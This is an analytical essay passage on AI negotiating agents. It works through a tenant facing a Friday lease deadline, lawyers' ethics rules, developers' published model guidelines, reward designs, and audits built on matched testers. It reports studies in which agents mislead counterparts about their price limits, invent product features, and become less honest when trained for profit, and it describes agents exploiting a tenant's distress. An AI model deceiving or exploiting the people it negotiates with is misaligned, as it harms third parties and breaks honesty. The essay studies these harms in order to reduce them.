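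Haiku 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, but its clients still lost about an eighth of the price by not having Opus. Clients of GPT-5-mini, by contrast, lost very little by not having GPT-5.2. One possible reason is that Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand, which laid out much of the problem for them. The agents in Project Deal had to judge what a broken bike was worth, decide what to ask for it and find a buyer. If this explanation is right, cheap agents will catch up first on standard goods with public prices and last on unusual ones, such as a second-hand car with a doubtful transmission. To test this directly, researchers could run several generations of cheap models against one fixed seller, then repeat the series each time the seller's model improved.

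Comparisons between standard models may also understate what a determined firm could do. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. It compared the models' results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and matched the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchors and pressure, and often missed possible gains even in simple games.

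A player can be exploitable without doing badly against most opponents. Suppose someone playing rock, paper, scissors chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who chooses at random, she wins as often as she loses, so her record doesn't show the weakness. But if an opponent notices the habit and always plays paper, she loses half the rounds and wins only a quarter.

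Negotiating agents are easy to study for weaknesses because they are products. A retailer can buy access to the assistant that most of its customers use, bargain with it ten thousand times, and keep whichever opening price and wording led to the highest final price. The retailer would have to find a weakness only once, because the assistant has the same habits for everyone who uses it, whereas a phrase that persuades one person may not persuade anyone else.

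## What a negotiating agent owes the other side

A retailer that looks for the wording that gets the most money out of its customers' assistant is doing roughly what every client hires a negotiator to do. Anyone who says that an agent owes the other side some restraint is asking the client to give up money, because each dollar the agent doesn't win goes to them.

### A tenant with until Friday

Suppose a property company uses a negotiating agent to renew leases by text message. One tenant pays $1,500 a month, and the company would rather renew at that rent than look for a new tenant. Similar apartments nearby rent for $1,600. The tenant would normally pay up to $1,700 to avoid moving. Near midnight, after a double shift, she writes that her lease ends on Friday, she has no time to look elsewhere, and she just needs this settled. Without a deal she would have to pay for a motel and storage,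 so she would now pay up to $2,000.

The surplus has grown from $200 to $500 a month, and an agent that understands her message can ask for $1,950. Accepting makes sense for her because it leaves her $50 a month better off than no deal. But over a year she pays $4,200 more than the going rent, and the agent can get this rent without telling her anything false.

Under one possible standard, the agent may not lie or exploit distress or confusion. It can't invent another applicant for the apartment, and if the tenant seems to think that the rent includes utilities, it has to correct her. Exploiting distress is harder to define, because her Friday deadline is also ordinary information about what a deal is worth to her, and negotiators use such information all the time. A workable test is whether the agent would have made the same offer if she had never mentioned the deadline. If it would have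 asked for $1,650, it has to ask for $1,650 now. It could still use the deadline to send her the lease sooner.

The company can run this test on software by deleting the sentence about Friday and repeating the negotiation. Nobody could run it on a human negotiator, who would still remember the sentence.

However, a rule about conduct doesn't stop the company from asking every tenant for $1,950 and refusing to change the price. Even though the agent treats all tenants alike, those with a deadline will pay, while those with time will leave or wait.

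A limit on the outcome would deal with this by capping the company's share of the surplus, say at 60%. The highest rent allowed would be $1,620 if the surplus is measured using the tenant's normal maximum of $1,700, but $1,800 if it is measured using her maximum that night. The cap would therefore let the company charge her $180 a month more because she is in trouble. The company could also raise the limit by overstating the lowest rent it would accept. If it claims that it would never renew below $1,700, the cap allows $1,880 that night. And an agent that needs to know her maximum to respect the cap has a reason to ask her the questions she would be wise not to answer.

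Under a standard of informed consent, any rent would be acceptable as long as the tenant knew what she was agreeing to. She would have to know that the agent works for the company, that it may use what she writes to set her rent, and what similar apartments cost. The warning about her messages is useful only if she reads it before she mentions that she needs an apartment by Friday. Knowing the going rent would help her more, but the company will be less willing to provide it. Even if she knows that her neighbors pay $1,600, she may sign at $1,950 because she still has no other apartment to move into by Friday.

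Limits on the agent's conduct look like the best of these protections for a single conversation, since anyone with the transcript and the software can check whether the agent followed them. Asking for consent adds some protection with little effort, but it doesn't help much when the tenant faces a deadline. A cap would probably work better if it were checked across all the company's leases than if the agent applied it to each tenant.

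### What lawyers may say

Lawyers have faced the same conflict for much longer. Most US states have adopted the American Bar Association's Model Rules in some form. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure.

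The ABA's official comment on the rule says that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, though a partly true but misleading statement can count as a false one. It makes an exception for bargaining, where by convention estimates of price or value, and statements about what settlement a party would accept, are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

A lawyer for the property company could therefore tell the tenant that the company won't go below $1,950, even though it would accept $1,500. The lawyer could keep quiet about the $1,600 apartments down the street, but could not invent a rival applicant. The tenant might pay $1,950 without anyone breaking Rule 4.1.

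Rule 4.3 gives her a little more protection, because she has no lawyer of her own. The company's lawyer may negotiate with her but may not claim or imply that they are neutral, and must try to correct her if she misunderstands whose side they are on. When her interests conflict with the company's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give her is to get a lawyer. A friendly chatbot could easily fail this standard, because a model trained to be helpful is likely to answer if she asks whether the lease is normal and whether she should sign.

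Alvin Rubin, a federal judge, argued in 1975 that a lawyer should not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other party. A 1980 draft of the ABA's Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation, but the ABA dropped that requirement before it adopted the rules in 1983. In *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980), the law professor James J. White argued that misleading the other side about one's true settling point is central to negotiation. He also pointed out that negotiations happen in private, so hardly anyone would discover a breach, and a strict rule would mostly burden the lawyers who obeyed it.

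### The case for stricter rules for machines

White's practical point is much weaker for software. A negotiating agent leaves a transcript of everything it writes, and the company can record the limits it gave the agent. An auditor could then check in seconds whether "we can't go below $1,950" matched the company's actual minimum.

The ABA's exception is also justified only if both sides know that bluffing is part of negotiation. Two lawyers both know that "my client won't take less" may be a bluff, so neither is deceived. A tired tenant may not know this, or may not expect a machine to bluff, since people in Shen and Jin's studies assumed that an algorithm's prices were well informed.

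An agent can also press its advantage across thousands of negotiations. Suppose it handles 100,000 renewals a year, 5% of the tenants mention an urgent deadline, and it gets an extra $150 a month from each of them. The extra rent comes to $9 million a year. An agent told only to maximize rent could start doing this without any manager choosing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants, and that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A lawyer who pressed one tenant too hard might reconsider the next morning, but an agent could renew several hundred leases in that time.

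A state can also suspend a lawyer's license, which gives the lawyer a personal reason to behave. An agent has no license to lose, so its developer has to build in restraint beforehand.

But a ban on lying about the agent's limit also makes that limit harder to keep private. Suppose the tenant asks whether $1,950 is the lowest rent the company would accept. If it is, the agent can say yes, and she will have reason to believe it. If the agent has room to move, it can only decline to answer, and she can infer that the rent could go lower. To keep the company's minimum private, the agent would have to decline every time, even when a truthful "yes" might save the deal. This puts the client at a disadvantage, but probably a modest one. In the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, agents that made more false claims did not earn more.

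### What the developers have written down

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic published the 84-page document on January 21, 2026, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Claude's "principals", the parties it acts for, are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's models, and end users.

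The constitution also covers how Claude should treat people who are not its principals, with negotiation as an example. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but should not represent that party's interests. It should not deceive or harm third parties on a principal's behalf. The constitution's standard of honesty rules out even white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements.

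This standard, as written, is stricter than Rule 4.1. If the company would take $1,500, Claude should not tell the tenant that the company can't go below $1,950. Claude models have not reliably met the standard. In the grocery bargains run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Claude agents often misled their counterparts about their own limits, and at least one made a false claim.

"Considerate" is also vague about money. It presumably rules out threatening or rushing the tenant, but it's unclear whether Claude may ask for $1,950.

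The tenant is a third party if the company's agent texts her, but if she types into a chat window on the company's website, she looks more like an end user, which would make her one of Claude's principals. Under the constitution, operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests, and Claude should not manipulate users through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. An agent negotiating rent has to work against her on price in either case. It would be odd if her protection depended on who started the conversation, and a rule written specifically for negotiation could avoid this.

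OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under its five values, models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms, and minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The tenant is clearly affected, and her overpayment is easy to foresee.

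How much this protects her depends on which rules the company can override. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy basically unchanged. He regrets that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference. It probably makes no difference to the tenant either, because a higher rent is the purpose of the negotiation rather than a side effect.

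A passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies more directly to the tenant's case. It warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, but it allows the model to point out consequences the person has overlooked. An agent following this advice would tell the company that the tenant is exhausted and short of time, that she may resent the rent later, and that the company might prefer to offer $1,650. It would not quietly give her a discount the company had not approved. If the company still wanted $1,950, the agent would have to comply unless a firmer rule forbade it. The Spec also says that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act, so an agent that may not lie could not have a second agent lie for it.

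These are statements of intent. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports.

### Law firms and signed mandates

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account of the report, two people with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Possible uses included haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), also covering the report, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models negotiating with each other on behalf of people with conflicting goals. Anthropic declined to comment.

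Lawyers can teach developers a good deal about honest advocacy, but they are a less obvious source of advice on reasonable outcomes, because the ABA left out of its rules a requirement that outcomes be reasonable.

Anthropic explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The interviews Anthropic held before Project Deal were an informal version of this. A signed document would help a client whose agent exceeded its instructions. It might also help settle whether the deploying organization, the AI provider or the person who wrote the prompt is responsible for an agent's deal, a question raised in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*. A signature would tend to place responsibility on the client, so AI providers have their own reasons to favor the idea.

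The tenant gains little from a mandate she can't see. People who deal with someone holding a power of attorney often ask to see it first. A property company could likewise show tenants the part of the mandate that covers the agent's conduct and keep its price limits private. She could then complain if the agent used her deadline against her after the company had promised it wouldn't.

Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check back with its client. A lawyer must promptly pass on a settlement offer unless the client has already said what is acceptable or has authorized the lawyer to decide. A company could likewise give its agent a range of acceptable rents and ask to hear about any offer outside it.

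In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents' misconduct towards the counterpart roughly doubled when they could consult a client. This is a reason to doubt that making an agent check with the company whenever a tenant mentions a hardship would protect the tenant, even though a person there would then have to decide whether to use the information. However, the client in the experiment was another model, and a human manager might show more mercy.

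Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have also looked at financial professionals. A US stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, together with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These measures all protect the client, and a certificate that also protected the tenant would need to include some test conversations in which the tenant is tired, confused or in a hurry.

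### Objections to restraint

The property company could complain that it is paying for an agent that works for the tenant. The complaint has some basis. 凤凰网 reports that in Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their clients had ranked lower so that every participant would get one. A client who wanted the better book could fairly call that disloyal.

A lawyer who refuses to lie for a client is not disloyal, because the client could know the limits before hiring the lawyer. An agent that secretly holds back betrays the company it negotiates for. But if its mandate says that it won't use a tenant's personal emergencies to raise the rent, the company can accept that or choose another agent.

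Clients may also lose less from restraint than they fear, since ruthless agents in Project Swap did better than considerate ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that figure comes from colleagues swapping books, whereas charging the tenant $1,650 instead of $1,950 costs the company $3,600 a year. Clients give up the most through restraint when the other side is desperate, so an average over ordinary deals understates the company's loss in the cases that matter.

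The loyalty objection is more troubling when the client is the weaker party. Michelle Vaccaro told the Financial Times that capable agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. Rules that restrict these agents would take away some of that help. A rule against exploiting distress would barely restrict the tenant's agent, because a property company is seldom in distress. A ban on bluffing would bind both sides equally, and the tenant might lose a useful tactic, such as falsely claiming that she has another apartment available.

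Competition among vendors is a harder problem. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design and sell agents. If one vendor's agent renews such leases at $1,650 and another's at $1,950, a large landlord will notice because, unlike a shopper, it signs enough leases to measure the difference.

Considerate agents can earn goodwill, but a company may still profit more from overcharging. In the experiments by Herold and colleagues, suppliers were more eager to deal again with a chatbot that had bargained collaboratively. Suppose, though, that losing a tenant costs the company $3,000 in empty weeks and cleaning, and that overcharging her makes her 50 percentage points more likely to leave at the end of the year. The expected loss is $1,500, less than half of the extra $3,600 she pays.

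A rule built into a few developers' models would bind many competing agents at once if most vendors build on those models, but only as long as they keep using them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a small open model tougher and less honest just by training it for profit, and any vendor could do the same. Unless the law holds every competitor to the same minimum, developers' voluntary rules are therefore likely to fail first in one-off deals with people who have no alternative.

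Economists may object that nobody can say what a fair rent is without knowing both reservation prices. This is a good argument against a cap on surplus share. It doesn't affect a rule against lying, and it is a weak argument against the rule on distress, which depends only on whether the rent would have been lower if the tenant had kept quiet.

Even a limit on outcomes can work without reservation prices if there is a market to compare with. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), proposed judging a price against what informed buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market. For the tenant, that is about $1,600, which the company almost certainly knows. The benchmark works less well for a broken folding bike or an unusual job. The going rent may also be more than many tenants can afford in a city with too few apartments.

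## Training an agent to bargain without exploiting

After deciding what their agent owes the other side, developers still have to train a model to behave that way. They usually make a model a better negotiator by rewarding it for the money it wins, so they have to add any restraint separately.

### Learning from profit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. To teach a model to buy used cars, a developer needs a simulated seller, usually another language model with a private minimum price. The two negotiate over the same car 16 times, and the conversations end differently because the buyer's wording varies at random. The buyer's score is its share of the surplus, so it scores 0.3 if it pays $9,400, 0.7 if it pays $8,600, and zero if there is no deal. The training software compares the 16 scores and adjusts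 the model to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the better conversations. It then repeats the process with other goods and prices.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their small model this way, with 64 bargaining situations in every step. The score doesn't depend on whether the model told the truth. If it got the car for $8,600 by inventing another seller, training makes it more likely to invent one again.

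Small changes to the score can have large effects. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer a score of −1 whenever it offered more than its budget. The buyer made such offers in about 10% of negotiations before training and in 0.1% afterwards.

Training doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate sample negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, though the models lost some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to a reward that gave the models no reason to prefer walking away to accepting a bad deal.

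### A tougher and less honest model

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer against an untrained seller, as a seller against an untrained buyer, and in both roles at once. They used two learning rules, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update. In the single-role experiments, the trained agent knew both sides' price limits, while its counterpart knew only its own. The table applies the results to the used car, with its $2,000 surplus. Failed negotiations count as zero in the average gain.

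| Trained agent | Change in price when a deal was made | Change in the agent's average gain | Change in its honesty score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −$908 | +$682 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −$918 | +$748 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +$690 | +$626 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +$944 | +$368 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, equivalent to charging $10,050 for a car the buyer values at $10,000. It also lost so many deals that it earned its client less than the GRPO seller, which was milder and more honest.

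The small model scored about 2 for honesty before training and about 1.3 after the worst of these drops. Training it for profit turned a fairly honest model into one about as misleading as the study's five off-the-shelf models already were.

Training one model as both buyer and seller pushed prices in the seller's favor. It also lowered the seller's honesty by 0.24 to 0.43 when each side knew only its own limit. In one condition with CISPO, the two sides' combined gain fell from 90% to 83% of what was possible, a loss of about $138 per car negotiation.

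The researchers then removed the messages and let the agents exchange only prices. These are the equivalent car prices when only the buyer knew both limits:

| Buyer | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $9,374 | $9,430 |
| Trained with GRPO | $8,706 | $8,704 |
| Trained with CISPO | $8,566 | $8,976 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer exploits the text channel. That seems right for CISPO, though even its silent buyer paid about $450 less than the silent untrained one. The GRPO buyer did just as well without messages, but the CISPO seller needed them. Without them, its prices stayed high, but it closed only 30% of its deals, down from 76%.

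The training software ranked the 16 conversations from worst to best and used the ranks instead of the actual profits. When the researchers used the actual profits instead, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved, while its price advantage shrank only from $918 to $798. A developer could therefore avoid much of this loss without rewarding honesty, by comparing training methods that earn similar profits and choosing the most honest.

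The effect held for goods costing up to $10,000, but the study trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no such effect in customer service. It first checked that an agent knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, and then gave the agent a business reason to refuse. Training with business-directed rewards didn't raise the rate of lying by more than noise, and training for honesty lowered it. Perhaps training more easily leads a model to misstate its own minimum price than to deny a refund it has just looked up.

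Training a seller for profit can also create value when the parties negotiate more than price. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. With the two larger models, the buyer lost about 90% of what the seller gained. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the combined value to both sides rose. The buyers were still worse off than with an untrained seller. The researchers trained each version only once, so a second run might divide the gains differently.

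### MERIT and the buyer's point of view

Oh and colleagues wanted models to bargain in the way people prefer. They built AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for nine kinds of goods, from cameras to wine, with complications such as a monopoly or a seller with a bad reputation. They score a buyer's agent with a formula called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power (NP) is how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer, divided by the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. Acquisition ratio (AR) measures how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted.

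The researchers set the weights by surveying 180 people, who compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. MERIT predicted these choices better than profit alone did. For example, a person who wants a professional camera may well prefer paying more for it to getting a bargain on a simpler one.

In markets with one product, giving six newer models the formula as they bargained raised their average score from 1.58 to 1.75. Oh and colleagues also trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred. The model's deal rate rose from 65% to 93% in markets with several products, but it hardly improved in markets with one.

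The people in the survey judged every negotiation from the buyer's side, so MERIT leaves out what the seller would have preferred. If the car's seller opens at $11,000 and the two sides agree on $9,000, the buyer's agent scores 2.20. It gets the maximum of 3 by paying $8,000, which leaves the seller with no gain, and lying to get that price doesn't lower its score.

The formula also gives the agent a higher score when the seller opens with an inflated price. If the seller opens at $12,000 and the two sides still agree on $9,000, the score rises to 2.27, although the buyer pays the same. An agent trained on this score might be as easily swayed by discounts as the shopper it represents.

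In all but the simplest market, the instructions allow the agents to deceive each other, and Oh and colleagues warn that this could normalize lying. They report that permission to deceive increased deal rates by more than ten percentage points, but the increase came from the markets with several products. With one product on sale, the deal rate hardly changed, so the result is poor evidence that a buyer's agent needs to lie.

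### Adding the other side to the reward

A developer can include the counterpart's interests directly in the agent's reward. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from a published system. Suppose the two sides split a surplus S. If the agent gains u, the counterpart gets S − u, so the agent is ahead by 2u − S. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent gets more than half the surplus.

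If the penalty is proportional to the lead, the reward is

u − β(2u − S)

Each extra dollar of gain adds one dollar to the reward and subtracts 2β dollars as a penalty. The extra dollar therefore raises the reward only if β is below 0.5, so the agent pushes to the counterpart's limit below that value and stops at an equal split above it. A developer who sets β to 0.4 hoping for a moderate agent gets one with the same target as an agent with no penalty.

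A penalty that grows with the square of the lead allows something in between:

u − γ(2u − S)²/S

The reward is highest where another dollar adds as much to the penalty as to the gain, which is where 4γ(2u − S)/S = 1. Solving for the agent's share gives

u/S = 1/2 + 1/(8γ)

With γ = 1, the agent aims for 62.5% of the surplus. For the car's seller, that is a price of $9,250. Raising it to $9,400 would bring in another $150 but increase the penalty from $125 to $320. If γ is 0.25 or less, the penalty is too weak to stop the agent from aiming for the whole surplus.

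Both formulas contain S, so the training software needs the counterpart's true reservation price. In a simulation the developer sets that price, but a real customer keeps hers private. The trained agent therefore can't apply the formula to her and relies on the patterns of opening offers and concessions that produced about 62.5% in training. If real customers concede faster than the simulated ones, the agent will take more from them by bargaining the same way.

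A simulation lets the developer choose which reservation price should count. For the tenant who has until Friday, that price could be the $2,000 she would pay that night or her normal $1,700. With γ = 1 and a landlord who would accept $1,500, the agent aims for $1,812.50 in the first case and $1,625 in the second, so using the normal figure protects her better.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that training alone can't reliably keep outcomes fair, so software should enforce limits while the agent runs. Enforcing limits this way would work well for a maximum rent, but not for a share of a surplus that the software can't measure.

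### Penalties for misleading the other side

A penalty for false statements needs less hidden information, because a seller knows her own minimum price and usually knows what is wrong with her car. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues tested such a penalty on a model that tries to persuade a buyer to view a house (*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, 2025).

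The house had five features, such as its size and whether it had a garage. A second model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature before and after the conversation. The further the conversation moved those beliefs from the truth, the worse the seller's score for misleading the buyer. This measure can catch true but misleading statements, and it agreed with human ratings better than the four alternatives the researchers tried.

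| Seller model | Success at the task | Misleading effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, trained only for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, trained to mislead less | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |

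Abdulhai and colleagues say that the penalty reduced deception without a significant sacrifice in performance, but the model's success score fell by a quarter, which a company would notice. The penalty may not have caused the drop, since the version trained only for success did no better, although that version also used a different learning method, which makes the comparison less reliable. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations looks like the better option for a company, because it halved the misleading effect with almost no loss in performance.

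PieArena gives a rough estimate of how much agents gain by lying when negotiating. Zhu and colleagues analyzed 3,270 multi-issue deals between models. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus, or about $65 on the used car. Most agents differed from each other by much less than one lie per message. The result is a correlation, and Pan and colleagues found no such advantage in their negotiations. A client whose agent stops lying therefore probably loses little on an ordinary deal.

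### Practice on simulated people in trouble

An honest agent can still charge a tenant a higher rent, such as $1,950, because she mentions a Friday deadline. To discourage this, a developer could train the agent on pairs of simulated tenants who differ only in whether they mention the deadline, and reduce its reward for any difference between the two rents. The developer can calculate this penalty without knowing what either tenant would pay. The agent could avoid the penalty by asking everyone for $1,950, but it would then lose reward on the leases that fell through. No published study appears to have trained a negotiating agent this way.

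Without such a penalty, practicing on weak counterparts teaches the agent to exploit them. The CISPO seller learned to charge more than the buyer's limit because the untrained buyer sometimes agreed. Liu and colleagues prevented this in their own training with software that blocked any reply in which the simulated seller went below its cost, but a real person bargaining with the agent has no software to block mistakes.

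Liu and colleagues also tested their trained buyer on a seller who begged for a higher price. The buyer took 70% of the surplus from this seller and 84% from an ordinary one. GPT-5.4, with no special training, took 42% from the begging seller and 44% from the ordinary one. The researchers attribute the untrained models' weak results against begging sellers to "artificial empathy", but begging made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which was a softer bargainer with everyone. Begging reduced the trained buyer's share by more, but the begging seller still did much worse against it than against GPT-5.4.

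An agent may also learn to treat only one simulated person well. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest model at ten times the usual learning rate, most of its gain came against a buyer played by the model family it had practiced against. If one company's model plays every tenant in training, an agent could likewise learn to be considerate only to that model, so a developer should use models from several companies and keep at least one out of training for testing.

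### Rules in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the rule into the model's instructions, without further training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* with models that write product listings for competing shops. The models were told to be honest but were under pressure to win sales, and they invented features in 63% to 80% of listings. No wording of the instructions fixed the problem across all the models.

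Telling the agent to be truthful had similarly mixed results in the house-viewing experiment. With the instruction, Gemma 27B's misleading effect fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but Llama 70B's rose from 0.67 to 0.75. A company that adds such an instruction to its agent's prompt can't assume it works, and may need to check again whenever it changes models.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. A sales agent steered towards honesty sold less, but at the same level of honesty it lost fewer sales than an agent that had only been prompted. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting a model from a large developer usually doesn't have.

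Yang and colleagues had more success by penalizing lies in a simulated marketplace, where customer complaints lowered a shop's rating and therefore its sales. The platform ignored complaints up to the rate that an honest shop would get by mistake, so honest sellers weren't penalized. When a shop's rating fell, a short note prompted its model to reconsider its behavior. The models then invented far fewer product features, but still invented some when it didn't affect their ratings.

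This depends on customers finding out. Someone who buys a "fully waterproof" jacket that leaks will complain after the first heavy rain, but the tenant has no reason to complain about a bluff because she never learns the company's real minimum. The company's own software could still catch the bluff by running the auditor's check on each message before sending it.

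## Testing an agent for exploitation

An agent can exploit a tenant without lying, for example by asking a tired tenant for $1,950 and a rested one for $1,650. Checking each message for bluffs won't reveal this, and each conversation may look acceptable by itself. To detect it, a tester has to send the agent two tenants who differ only in how tired they are and compare the rents.

### Testers in car showrooms

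Investigators used this method on people long before language models existed. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), enforcement of the US ban on steering home buyers by race has historically relied on pairs of testers with similar backgrounds and needs.

The closest precedent for testing a haggling agent is a study of car dealers. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area. Two testers, one of them always a white man, bargained for the same model of car at each dealership, usually a few days apart. All the testers were aged 28 to 32, had three or four years of college, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They didn't know that a second tester would visit or that the study was about discrimination.

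Each tester waited for the dealer's first offer and countered with the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships, testers then kept splitting the difference between the two sides' offers. At others, they raised their offer each time by 20% of the gap between it and the sticker price, whatever the dealer did. With a sticker price of $12,000 and a last offer of $10,000, the next offers would be $10,400 and then $10,720. The visit ended when the dealer accepted an offer or refused to go on, and the testers did not buy any cars.

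| Tester | Dealer's profit at first offer | Dealer's profit at final offer | Extra final profit compared with white men (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $90 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $410 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,100 |

The difference for white women could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer his partner received, after bargaining that lasted 45 minutes on average. No tester could have noticed this from a single visit.

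In an earlier test described by Ayres (1995), dealers asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice. In the later test, Black men fared worst. That test used only five Black men and eight Black women, so differences in personal manner may have affected which group fared worst, although the researchers found little sign of this. A software auditor can avoid this problem by changing one word about a customer and leaving everything else the same.

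Ayres and Siegelman suspected that dealers were partly guessing how much each kind of buyer would pay, though their data didn't settle the question. Black testers got no better offers from Black-owned dealerships. A sales agent trained for profit could learn to make similar guesses from a customer's name or spelling, even if its developers weren't prejudiced.

### Writing matched counterparts

To audit the property company's agent, the auditor first sets the reservation prices. If the company will accept no less than $1,500 a month and the tenant will pay no more than $1,700, she can convert any agreed rent into a share of the $200 surplus. She then writes pairs of tenant profiles that differ in one trait.

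| Trait | First tenant | Second tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Says her lease is up for renewal | Says her lease ends on Friday |
| Language fluency | Writes standard English | Makes the same offers in halting English |
| Age | Mentions being 34 | Mentions being 79 |
| Skill | Concedes slowly | Concedes quickly |
| Model strength | Sends an agent running on a flagship model | Sends an agent running on a small model |

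Urgency is hard to isolate because a tenant with a real deadline would pay more and probably give way sooner, so a higher rent might come from her own concessions rather than from the agent's behavior. Having the tenant follow a script solves this, as it did in Chicago. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for consumers, changes only the counterpart's wording in some conditions and keeps its concessions on the same schedule. Another part of the test adds a sentence to the agent's first message that only the counterpart can see. An auditor could likewise add "my lease ends on Friday" to the copy of the simulated tenant's message that the company's agent reads. The tenant wouldn't see the addition, so it would start out bargaining exactly as before.

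An auditor can easily change two things at once by mistake. In the house negotiations run by Shah and colleagues, any party with a poor outside option was also short of time, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Leaving out a detail can also distort a comparison. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary a new hire should request or an employer should offer, and varied the hire's pronouns. Eight of the ten largest gaps they found between pronoun conditions came from comparing prompts that had a sentence about pronouns with prompts that didn't. An auditor should therefore compare a 79-year-old tenant with a 34-year-old tenant, not with one who gives no age.

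Differences in skill and model strength need more careful interpretation, because a better bargainer gets better terms from almost anyone. Bergemann and colleagues describe a seller that opens very high and then concedes only as much as it must. This seller took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and how much other buyers paid depended on how firmly they resisted. To judge whether an agent is unusually hard on weak bargainers, the auditor could send the same tenants to another vendor's agent. She doesn't need this comparison to test for age or fluency if the two tenants make identical offers.

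The auditor should also test the complete product, because a company's customers deal with the model and its safeguards together. Liang and Xu left out the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that companies put around procurement agents, to see how the models bargain without them. Both the model and its safeguards can change with an update, so the audit needs repeating.

### Four things to compare

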